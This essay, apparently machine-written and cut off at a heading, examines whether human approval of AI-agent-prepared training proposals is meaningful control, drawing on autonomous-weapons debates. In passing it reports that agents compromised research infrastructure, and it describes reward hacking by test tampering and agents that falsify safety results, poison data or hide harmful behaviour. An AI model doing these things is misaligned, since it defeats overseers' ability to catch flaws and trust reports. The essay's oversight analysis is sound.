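# Meaningful human control over AI development decisions prepared by AI systems

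## How AI systems prepare training decisions, and what an approval is for

Companies that develop large AI models now use their existing models to help build the next ones. AI agents, systems that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, write code, run experiments, analyse the results and suggest what to try next. Automated AI R&D is the usual name for research and engineering in which AI systems do much or all of the work. A researcher, manager or committee keeps the formal authority and must still accept the agents' work before it enters the company's code or an expensive computation begins.

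An approver can have formal authority but little influence over the decision. Approving proposals regardless of whether they are sound is rubber-stamping. The debate on autonomous weapons produced the term "meaningful human control" for the opposite standard, which requires people to have real rather than nominal control over what a system does. Judging whether an approval inside an AI company could meet such a standard requires knowing what the approver decides, who prepared the material and what difference the approval makes.

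### How developers build a model, and where people sign off

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, its parameters, which determine how it responds to an input. Developers obtain these numbers through training runs rather than writing them by hand. A training run is one execution of the process that changes the parameters, using chosen data, a chosen objective and a set amount of computing power.

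The training objective is the quantity that the run pushes the model to increase or reduce. In the first and largest run, it is usually accuracy at predicting the next piece of text. Later runs often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the run adjusts the parameters to make high-reward attempts more likely. The reward is only a proxy for what the developers want. If a programming task gives a reward whenever the tests pass, a model can get it by repairing the code or by tampering with the tests, and nothing in the training process favours repairing the code.

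Developers also collect documents, practice tasks and worked examples, and set their proportions, known as the data mixture. Engineers then write the code that spreads the run over thousands of chips, try the change on small models first, and watch the large run for crashes and strange behaviour. Developers then test what the model can do and how safely it behaves, and someone decides whether to continue, go back or release it.

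Sign-off happens at several points along this path. At the smallest scale, an engineer accepts a code change into the shared codebase. Larger approvals commit computing power to a run, extend a run already under way, or release the finished model. Some of these approval steps are still being developed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI describes that level of rigour as an aspiration and is still working on a framework to codify the practice.

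Later approvals depend on earlier ones. The person who agrees to extend a run relies on code a colleague merged months before and on tests someone else selected.

### How much of the work AI systems do

As of May 2026, more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase came from its model Claude, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The company considers the 80% figure conservative because its method of attributing lines has gaps and because other automated tools, not people, produced some of the remaining lines.

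The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that access to Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, let them produce about four times as much as they would have with no AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, since respondents may not have thought hard about their own biases and other research has found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

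Anthropic distinguishes engineering (writing code, building infrastructure, overseeing training) from research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next). Claude does best at research when someone else has set the goal. In one test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code has, and that it should not be read as a speed-up of real training.

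Agents have also designed their own experiments. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude-powered agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Humans picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but they contributed little beyond that direction.

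In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three quantities for public reporting: how much of the R&D AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. On the first, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026, the figure in the headline of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the definition of "leads" from the automation scale of the research group Epoch AI. Claude leads when it is "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Over 90% of the work was at the level "AI collaborates" or higher.

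The definition thus includes approval. In about a quarter of Anthropic's R&D work, the human's remaining role is to supervise, correct and approve. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can meet the definition without understanding the output.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, described this as three days of research output for each human day. That overstates the result, because OpenAI counted the hours that agents ran, and an agent can run for hours without producing anything. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would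 take a skilled researcher a few days.

Success rates are better evidence of how much the agents can do alone. OpenAI published a second post under the same title in November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main estimates. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The estimates also differed widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves a model to its users. Agents may have finished some of the remaining tasks with help. In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention.

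This evidence calls for caution for two reasons. First, AI systems did part of the measuring. A Claude model judged whether Claude's coding sessions had succeeded, and OpenAI used what it calls an agentic classifier to sort its tasks into successes and failures, leaving out those with an uncertain outcome. Second, outside checks are hard to publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The direction of change is beyond serious doubt because the companies' measures all agree on it, but the exact percentages deserve less trust.

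### The decisions that people still make

According to OpenAI's September post, its staff still choose what the research should aim at and which ideas and findings deserve a follow-up, and they also "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems." In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the company still considered humans central to AI development. Anthropic similarly sees the human advantage, for now, in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach, although its own tests suggest that models are improving at these judgments.

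People have used this authority to stop training. In July 2026, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service in which training took place, restored it under tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. But a security breach is an unusually easy case for an approver because the reason to stop is obvious. In an ordinary week, approvers have to decide whether to go ahead with something that looks fine.

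OpenAI's breakdown of agent activity tells us more about the ordinary case. The company sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases of AI R&D (decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate). Every category grew between January and August 2026, with notable growth in technical help and run monitoring, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the output.

This appears to support the claim that people decide. But an approval belongs to the first phase, and the evidence for it comes from the other five, where agents write the code, watch the runs, examine the results and draft the findings. OpenAI also measured activity by counting tokens, the small units of text that a model produces, and the volume of text is a poor guide to influence. A recommendation to proceed takes a dozen words, while the experiments behind it may fill thousands of pages, so a token count would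 assign nearly all of that text to building and running.

### A red line without criteria

Scientists had singled out human approval as a safeguard before most of these figures existed. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a forum of scientists, issued a consensus statement whose signatories included winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. One of its red lines is that AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance."

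The sentence sets two conditions: human assistance and explicit approval. Assistance could be assumed while people wrote the code and ran the experiments, but where Claude leads a task, people now only supervise and correct it. Human control therefore depends mostly on approval, which only has to be explicit, so clicking a button is enough.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, April 2025) addresses this gap. Clymer, Duan and colleagues held a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking, and found that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear." Their paper doesn't fully define the term, but it makes four recommendations, two of which apply once AI agents automate most of a company's internal research and engineering. The first of those two bears directly on approval. It says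 that developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train their systems, test them and satisfy themselves that they are safe, including the design of safeguards and the experiments that evaluate risk.

Clymer and colleagues add that developers must understand how their models came about, as well as know the facts. For example, an approver may know that a run will use a new reward and that test scores rose by four points in a trial. The approver begins to understand the run when they can explain why the new reward would raise the scores, what else it might encourage, and which result would have counted against it. Clymer and colleagues also warn developers against relying on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling justification for trusting those systems.

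The standard is this demanding because of the failures Clymer and colleagues have in mind. An agent with goals of its own could plant dangerous material in the training data it generates, falsify the results of a safety experiment, insert bugs that slow the work down, or fail to report harmful behaviour in another model. An approver who knows only the reported facts would see nothing wrong in any of these cases, because the agent has corrupted those facts. Approvers need the same understanding to catch honest errors, because an agent that has misread its instructions will report good results for the wrong task.

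Clymer and colleagues say a company has reached their point of automation when giving up AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. Anthropic's staff poll suggests that one company may already be there. If people produce four times as much with AI as without it, removing the AI would cut their output by three quarters, whereas removing half of the people would cut it by roughly half. The poll rests on self-assessment and Anthropic itself discounts it, but the company would still meet the definition if the true factor were anything above two. Clymer and colleagues meant their thresholds as aids to communication, not binding triggers, so passing one does not automatically require a company to act.

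The paper does not say how an outsider could tell that developers understand the details. Bodkin and colleagues, writing eighteen months later, take the stricter position that approving AI-written output without understanding it is meaningless. They also observe that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said at what value of its published metrics it would limit automation.

### A proposal to train a successor

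A hypothetical case makes the approver's task concrete. Agents at an AI company have spent two weeks on improvements to its current model, and they now propose a reinforcement-learning run for the successor. A proposal, in the sense used here, is everything that an AI system puts before a person for approval. This one has five parts:

- a changed reward, which now pays extra when the model finishes a software task in fewer steps
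- a new data mixture, with a larger share of practice tasks that the agents wrote themselves
- evaluation results from smaller trial runs, most of them better than the current model's
- a two-page summary
- a recommendation to proceed

The approver is the research lead who controls the computing budget. She can accept the proposal, change it or refuse it. She did not write any of the code or run any of the trials.

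The proposal may be sound, or it may contain a flaw that the two pages do not show. For example, the bonus for fewer steps might teach the model to skip its own checks, or some of the new practice tasks might resemble the evaluation questions so closely that the better scores reflect familiarity rather than skill. Removing a flaw from a trained model can require retraining and, as Bodkin and colleagues note, the flaw may never be detected.

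### What an approval adds

It is hard to tell from a single case whether the research lead's approval does any good, but over many cases this can be calculated. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning and do not estimate how often real proposals are flawed.

Suppose that agents submit 200 proposals in a year, of which 10 are flawed and 190 are sound. Without an approver, all 200 go ahead, and 5% of them are flawed. If an approver refuses 8 of the flawed proposals and 19 of the sound ones, she approves 173, of which 2 are flawed, and the flawed share falls to about 1.2%. A less attentive colleague refuses a tenth of each kind, 1 flawed proposal and 19 sound ones. He approves 180, of which 9 are flawed, so the share is still 5%.

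| Approver | Flawed refused (of 10) | Sound refused (of 190) | Approved | Flawed share of approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 200 | 5% |
| Refuses a tenth of each kind | 1 | 19 | 180 | 5% |
| Tells most flawed from sound | 8 | 19 | 173 | about 1.2% |

The detection rate is the share of flawed proposals that an approver refuses or sends back. It is 80% for the careful approver and 10% for her colleague. The false refusal rate is the share of sound proposals that an approver refuses or sends back, and it is 10% for both.

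If *b* is the share of flawed proposals among those submitted, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false refusal rate, the flawed share among approved proposals is

*b*(1 − *d*) / [*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)].

When *d* equals *f*, the expression reduces to *b*, and approval changes only the number of projects that go ahead. This is true however strict the approver is, unless they refuse everything. An approver who refuses half of all proposals at random looks strict but leaves the flawed share unchanged. Approval lowers that share only to the extent that the detection rate exceeds the false refusal rate, which requires the decision to depend in some way on whether the proposal is sound. Rubber-stamping in the strict sense therefore includes random refusal as well as automatic consent.

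A good approver can look like an obstacle. In the same example, 19 of the careful approver's 27 refusals, about 70%, were mistakes. If the agents improve until only 2 proposals in 200 are flawed, and she keeps the same two rates, roughly one refusal in thirteen will be justified. Colleagues who see her hold up a dozen sound projects for each flawed one she stops may well press her to approve proposals more readily, even though the remaining flaws could be the serious ones. Both rates count every flaw as equal, so an 80% detection rate offers little reassurance if the fifth she misses includes a reward that teaches the next model to cheat.

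A false refusal delays one line of work, but it may do less harm than it seems to, because the chips can be used for other work. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. This was a single week under a general restriction, so it gives only a rough idea of what happens when an approver turns down one proposal.

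In the invented example, readers know from the start which ten proposals are flawed, but a real company has no such list. Its records show that one approver refused 27 proposals and another refused 20, and nobody could tell from those totals alone which approver, if either, had made the approved runs safer.

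## Meaningful human control, from weapons to training runs

Diplomats and military lawyers faced a similar problem years before AI companies did. An autonomous weapon, once launched, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Many governments agreed that people should stay in control of such weapons, but they did not agree on what this required of the operator. In 2013, the British non-profit Article 36, which works for public scrutiny of weapons, began to call for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks.

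### The four elements

Article 36 explained the phrase in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a paper that its managing partner, Richard Moyes, prepared for a UN meeting of experts in April 2016. The paper starts from the premises that there is broad agreement that a machine should not apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense. Some human control is therefore necessary, and it must be substantial. The word "meaningful" refers to this threshold without specifying exactly where it lies.

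The paper proposes four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information, so that users know what they want to achieve, how the weapon works and where it will operate
- a human decision made while the facts still hold, and a way to step in afterwards
- accountability to a certain standard

Predictability depends on the surroundings as much as on the machine. A missile that behaves identically on every test range can still behave unexpectedly in a city. Article 36 concludes from this that, in equally complex environments, humans have less control over a weapon that operates independently across a larger area and for a longer time. People and vehicles enter and leave the area after launch, and the commander's aims may change. A reliable weapon seldom fails, and its design prevents failures from causing outcomes its users want to avoid. A transparent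 weapon is one that the people who use it in practice can understand.

The commander also needs to know which objects the weapon will treat as targets, how large the blast will be and who is in the area. Many people and instruments may supply these facts, but someone must have them all together to make an informed judgement. The facts go out of date, so the judgement must be prompt, and people may need a way to stop a weapon that operates for a long time. Accountability extends beyond the commander to the organisations that build the weapon, maintain it and provide the information.

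In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Moyes and the researcher Heather Roff restated these elements for technology in general. They treat a technology as a tool for turning a user's intent into outcomes. The user should be able to question the system about the goals and reasoning behind its actions. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the harm at stake. Accountability also works in advance, because people who expect to face consequences adjust what they do. Little in this version is specific to weapons, so it is the easiest to apply to AI development.

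### Control or judgment

The US Department of Defense refers to human judgment rather than meaningful human control. Its Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This requirement is looser because a commander can exercise judgment in deciding to launch a weapon and then have no means of affecting what it does, whereas control implies such means. The word "appropriate" also lets the required level of judgment vary with the weapon and the mission.

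A practical defence of the flexible wording is that guns and missiles that automatically shoot down incoming shells leave no time for a person to decide on each shot, and few people object to them. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote the case for the other wording, that "control" is more precise than the image of a person in a "loop" and less passive than "judgment". Article 36 prefers "meaningful" to "appropriate" because it states a general requirement and suggests human meaning rather than an administrative procedure.

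Governments have argued over these words under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2024 draft from the treaty's expert group would have prohibited using autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". In early 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair moved this concept from the part of the text on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons.

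According to United Nations transcripts, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The wording had changed again, to "control and human judgment". Greece told the meeting that it preferred the earlier version but could support this one. Turkey also accepted the new wording, but said that it creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

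In November the member states failed to agree on treaty negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they gave the expert group until the end of 2028 to work out an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia also refused to accept the word "negotiate". Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, but the member states decide by consensus. The International Committee of the Red Cross still calls for "meaningful human control", a phrase that has no agreed legal definition after thirteen years.

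### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven looked for a definition in the philosophy of free will, where John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had given two conditions for when people control their actions well enough to be responsible for them. First, the process by which a person decides must respond to reasons, so that a strong reason to act differently would, in enough cases, lead the person to do so. Someone with a fear of open spaces fails this condition if they see a reason to help an injured person in the street but cannot act on it. Second, the process must be the person's own. A brainwashed person fails this condition even if they respond to reasons, because the reasons are someone else's.

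Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then extend the process to include the machines and organisations through which people act. They recast responsiveness to reasons as tracking, which requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people meant to control it. They recast ownership as tracing, which requires that an outcome can be traced to at least one person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it.

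Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. On Nozick's account, a true belief is knowledge only if the person would not hold it if it were false and would still hold it if it were true in somewhat different circumstances. Similarly, a sensor meant to detect children near a target tracks their presence if it would report them whenever they were there, and only then. A good record does not prove that a system tracks what it is meant to detect. They give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and seemed to do so without fail. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the program was detecting the snow, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

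Full tracking requires that the facts shape what people believe when they rely on the system, and that those people's reasons shape what the system does. The people need not be the operators, since a system can also track the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers. Control does not guarantee a good outcome. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and is guilty because of that control.

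Tracing allows responsibility to begin before the harmful act. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is still responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. For an autonomous system, at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails in this case because no one meets both requirements.

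Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that simply designating the safety driver as responsible would not have achieved tracing in the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The responsible person also needs suitable training and a system that makes it feasible to act. Kozlovski notes that the theory deliberately leaves open whether that person only needs to know how the system usually behaves or needs an expert's understanding of its inner workings.

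In legal and ethical arguments about weapons, the person in control has three more specific roles. As a fail-safe, the person catches errors that the machine's own safeguards miss. Even a machine that outperforms people on average can make mistakes that no person would, as when image-recognition systems mistook school buses for ostriches. The person also makes accountability possible. A conviction for a war crime requires intent or knowledge, and if a weapon does something nobody foresaw, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer may all have had neither. Finally, the person acts as a moral agent, so that a person, not a device, decides whether someone dies.

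These roles matter to different degrees in AI development. A fail-safe is useful when a model can earn its reward by tampering with the tests. Accountability also matters because, although few training mistakes are crimes, colleagues, regulators or courts may later ask who made a decision and why. The argument about moral agency depends on the killing of a particular person, which a training run does not involve. The main reasons for human approval of training runs are therefore to catch errors and to make someone answerable for them.

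### Judging each attack or setting the terms beforehand

People who accept the need for meaningful control still disagree about when someone has to exercise it. Article 36 calls for human judgement on each attack because the law of war places duties on the people who plan or decide upon an attack. They must verify the objective, choose the means and call the attack off if circumstances require it. A machine therefore may not move from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgement. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, adds that an operator must decide close in time to each attack.

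An attack can include many shots at many objects, so the demand depends on how much counts as a single attack. Article 36 fears that autonomous weapons will broaden what counts as one attack. If a commander could treat a month of operations across a province as a single attack, one judgement would cover hundreds of strikes, including some that would be unlawful if assessed separately.

The legal researcher Mark Roorda argues that a commander can exercise control before launching an autonomous weapon. NATO's targeting procedures guide planners in choosing an objective and a weapon, so that they use an autonomous weapon only where it will behave as they intend. If a commander sends it somewhere unsuitable, responsibility traces back to that choice. But conditions change. Israel's Harpy NG, a drone that attacks radar installations, can search for targets for up to nine hours, during which an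 enemy can move a mobile radar next to a hospital.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept part of Roorda's argument. They agree that control does not require closeness in time or space, and that it includes clear rules about who is responsible for what. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because requiring commanders to understand a weapon does not ensure that they can. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using one. It includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in the particular place where it would be used, whether staff could deactivate it at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

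The way training runs work settles part of this dispute. A run repeatedly adjusts billions of parameters, and nobody can approve each adjustment, so people control what happens inside a run mostly through the objective, data and limits they set beforehand. The proposal to train a successor includes one such specification, a bonus for fewer steps. Like most specifications, it can be met in ways nobody intended, and a model could earn the bonus by skipping its own checks.

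The same dispute arises when a company decides which training runs need a person's approval. It can require a decision on every run, or let agents start runs themselves within limits on computing power, data and permitted rewards. Article 36's concern about how much a single decision covers applies here too. A research lead who approves a whole quarter's reinforcement-learning programme may be approving forty runs, including some she would have refused individually. Limits set in advance work well for small experiments whose failures are familiar and stay inside the test environment, but much less well for a successor model's main run, because it is larger than anything the agents have tried and later work will build on it.

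### Is the phrase too vague to bind anyone?

A common objection is that "meaningful" could mean almost anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that this is a practical problem, because without a detailed account of the principle, lawmakers cannot derive rules from it and engineers cannot derive designs. Article 36 replies that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" are equally vague until someone spells out the elements of control. It sees the word as marking what governments still have to negotiate. It also suspects that some diplomats dislike the phrase because it did not come from a government.

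This defence supports using the phrase to open a negotiation well, but supports using it as a rule poorly. After years of talks, Turkey could join a consensus on "control and human judgment" while stating that the words added no new legal standard. An AI company could likewise promise meaningful human control over its training runs without changing anything it does.

Tracking and tracing are more definite, because we can say what would violate them, but people still have to decide whose reasons count and how responsive a system has to be. Kozlovski raises the further problem that the relevant reasons may not favour any single course of action. Suppose the successor could be somewhat faster or somewhat more thorough, and a sensible person could defend either choice. The agents have to write some reward, and any reward will strike a particular balance between the two. If the proposal does not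 mention this choice, the research lead will be answerable for a decision she did not know she was making.

The vagueness of "meaningful human control" probably does more harm in AI development than in the law of war. Lawyers can apply the word "control" to an attack, which treaties recognize and which carries established duties. Training decisions have no equally settled unit, so a company that adopts the phrase largely decides for itself what counts as compliance. The elements of meaningful human control are useful only if they become conditions that somebody could check.

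### The conditions applied to a proposal

The research lead reviewing the agents' proposal can ask for a good deal under the four elements. To show that the new reward has predictable effects, the agents should have written down, before running the trials, what they expected it to do. The results should have matched those predictions at more than one model size, because a larger model may find shortcuts that a smaller one could not. The run is reliable in the relevant sense if it saves copies of the model at intervals (checkpoints) and halts automatically when its behaviour leaves a set range. If it fails, the team then loses some computing time but not the whole model.

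Transparency requires that she be able to open the reward code, read a random sample of the practice tasks the agents wrote, and ask the agents why they made a particular choice. She also needs a way to check their answers against the logs, because an unsupported explanation from the agents gives her no more evidence than the proposal did.

Besides the scores, she needs to know the intended outcome, what behavior the reward actually reinforces, and what the successor will be used for, which at this company includes preparing later training runs. The intended outcome must specify what the run must not produce, such as a model that works faster by checking less. The evidence must also be current. If the agents revised the reward code after the trials, the results are for a different run from the one she is approving. She must also be able to stop the run while stopping it still helps.

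Accountability has to rest with the research lead and the colleagues who chose the evaluations, because the agents cannot bear it. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the UN draft's similar statement that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. The campaign added that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have meaningful control. If the research lead could not have found the flaw, blaming her for it does not show that she was in control.

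Tracking depends on what would have happened if the facts had been different. If some practice tasks closely resemble the evaluation questions, scores would rise whether or not the model had become more skilful, just as the husky program would have answered "wolf" for any animal in the snow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores rise in 90% of cases when a new data mixture improves skill, and also in 90% of cases when it only makes the questions familiar. Higher scores then can't help the research lead tell the two apart. A set of questions that the agents had never seen would help, because a model that had only become familiar with the old ones should do worse on it.

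The other link requires her reasons to shape the training run. If she decides to cap agent-written tasks at a tenth of the data, the data mixture and the code that loads it have to change to match. An approval form with a comment box would fail this test if no agent or engineer acted on her comments, however good they were.

The two rates used earlier to measure an approver also help measure tracking. She tracks the soundness of proposals if she would refuse a flawed one and accept a sound one. Ideally, her detection rate would be 100% and her false refusal rate zero. If the two rates are equal, her decisions do not track soundness at all. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require perfect tracking and accept that people may have to set a reliability threshold for each purpose. But the rates are only evidence of tracking, because they come from proposals that agents have actually submitted.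 An approver who has learned to spot one kind of flaw may have an excellent detection rate until the agents produce a different kind.

Tracing fails easily in this example. The research lead knows she is responsible for the decision but has never looked closely at the reward. An engineer on her team knows that earlier bonuses for speed led models to skip steps, but assumes the lead has taken this into account. The agents may have recorded the same problem in a log. Tracing holds only if, before signing, the research lead learns what the engineer knows and can explain both what the reward is for and how it could go wrong.

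### Where a training run differs from an attack

The effects of an attack usually appear soon and in a limited area, while the effects of a training decision may appear months later, across millions of conversations and coding sessions. Under Article 36's rule that greater area and duration reduce control, a person who approves a model's main training run has less control over the eventual consequences than a person who approves almost any single attack. Tests before release help, but testers can only sample the ways people will use the model.

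But much of a training decision can be reversed, unlike a missile strike. A company can stop a run, return to an earlier checkpoint or decide not to release the model. OpenAI's two-week pause in July 2026 showed that a large developer can stop reinforcement learning when it has a clear reason. The research lead could therefore approve the first tenth of the run and decide again after seeing the results. This makes her first approval less critical, but only for flaws that someone will notice, and a model that has learned to skip its checks may look better on every graph. Reversal also becomes harder with time, and if the company publishes the model's parameters, it can't recall the copies.

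Weapons and training runs also differ in how much time people have to decide. Militaries automate some weapons, such as defences against incoming shells, because an attack can leave no time for human approval. The research lead is under no comparable time pressure when she decides whether to start a run. Three more days of study might delay a release or let a competitor get ahead, which may feel like an emergency inside the company, but the company can choose to accept the delay. The military argument for speed therefore does not justify very fast approvals here. It is more relevant during a run, when a fault can spread faster than a person can respond and an automatic halt is the better safeguard.

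One person also probably cannot understand a large training run. One group may know the reward, another the data and a third the code that spreads the work over thousands of chips. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airline pilots, who face a milder form of this problem. Pilots have to check, or have others check, that an aircraft will let them do what they ought to do, but they must rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If one of those people failed in their duty, responsibility for an accident may trace back to that person.

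The research lead could rely on colleagues in the same way. She would need to know which claims in the proposal matter most, who vouches for each of them and what that person actually checked. Each colleague would need to know that she was relying on them. This standard is weaker than complete personal understanding, but it is probably the most a large company can achieve. It fails if the colleagues have also accepted the agents' work without reading it.

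The comparison with weapons is weakest when it comes to what a training run produces. The successor may write the next proposal, choose the trials and summarise the results, whereas a missile does not plan the next strike. A flaw that the research lead misses can therefore weaken the information she uses for later decisions. In the earlier invented example, about 1.2% of what the careful approver accepted was flawed. If a flaw in the successor makes its proposals less informative and her detection rate drops from 80% to 40%, that share rises to about 3.4%, even though she is working as carefully as before. Much of the weapons literature is about controlling single attacks, and it offers little help with this problem.

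### Gates and switches

An approver's place in the process can also hide how little control they have. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies human involvement by what happens if the person does nothing. A person is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without them, as when a computer waits for approval. A person is corrective if the process produces a decision by default but they can prevent, change or override it, as when a computer allows a short time for a veto before it acts. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. They regard the two as different in kind, whereas older scales of automation treat approval and veto as neighbouring steps.

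The research lead is a gate because the run does not start until she signs. A mandatory sign-off remains a gate even when it becomes routine, which is why Baum and Laux deny that such a position amounts to oversight. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and able to monitor the process consciously and intervene when necessary, so as to reduce the risks substantially. A person who clicks "approve" every time does not meet this definition, even though the process cannot proceed without them. The less attentive approver in the earlier example was necessary for all 180 of the runs he approved, but the share of flawed runs was the same as it would have been without him.

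Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person who can stop a process may give better protection than a perfunctory approval step. But if the person responsible is ill or overwhelmed, a run that needs their approval does not proceed, whereas a run that needs only the absence of a veto goes ahead. People who hold a veto also have to stay alert to a process in which they otherwise take no part. A training run lasts long enough to use both arrangements, with one person's approval needed to start it and another person able to stop it. The reason to use two people is that someone who has to act to keep a process moving is part of it, and Baum and Laux warn that this can compromise the distance that oversight needs.

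People who set limits in advance on the rewards or computing power that agents may use exercise what Baum and Laux call anticipatory control. Under their scheme, this control counts as corrective only if those people can later examine how the agents behaved within the limits and revise the limits. Limits that nobody can revisit are part of the design. This requirement answers part of the objection to Roorda's position, because it makes the people who plan an operation responsible for learning when their plans no longer fit. It does not help with a run already under way, which someone still has to watch.

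Neither position settles how the person arrives at a judgement. Baum and Laux ask whether someone could, in principle, have formed the same judgement independently. A judge who receives a computer-generated risk score can also study the case and the law, but a surgeon who sees a tumour's boundaries only through a computer-generated overlay has no separate view to compare it with. The research lead is in the judge's position if she has read the reward code and looked through the practice tasks herself. If everything she knows about the trial runs comes from the agents' account, she is closer to the surgeon, and even if she had a switch as well as a gate, she would not know when to use the switch.

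## Automation bias in the person who approves

Even if the research lead has read the reward code herself, she may still approve the run mainly because the agents recommended it. Automation bias is the tendency to leave the checking to a machine, and so to accept its output or miss what it fails to report. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn that this bias erodes a user's ability to control an AI system meaningfully, since people may favour its suggestion even over information that contradicts it.

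Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A person makes a commission error by following a machine's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence. A person makes an omission error by failing to notice a problem that the machine did not flag. Suppose the agents state that none of their practice tasks resemble the evaluation questions. If the research lead accepts this after reading a sample that contains near copies, she makes a commission error. She makes an omission error if the trial logs show the model skipping its own checks, but the summary leaves this out and she never opens the logs. In both cases, her signature looks the same as it would on a sound proposal.

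### Two errors in a flight simulator

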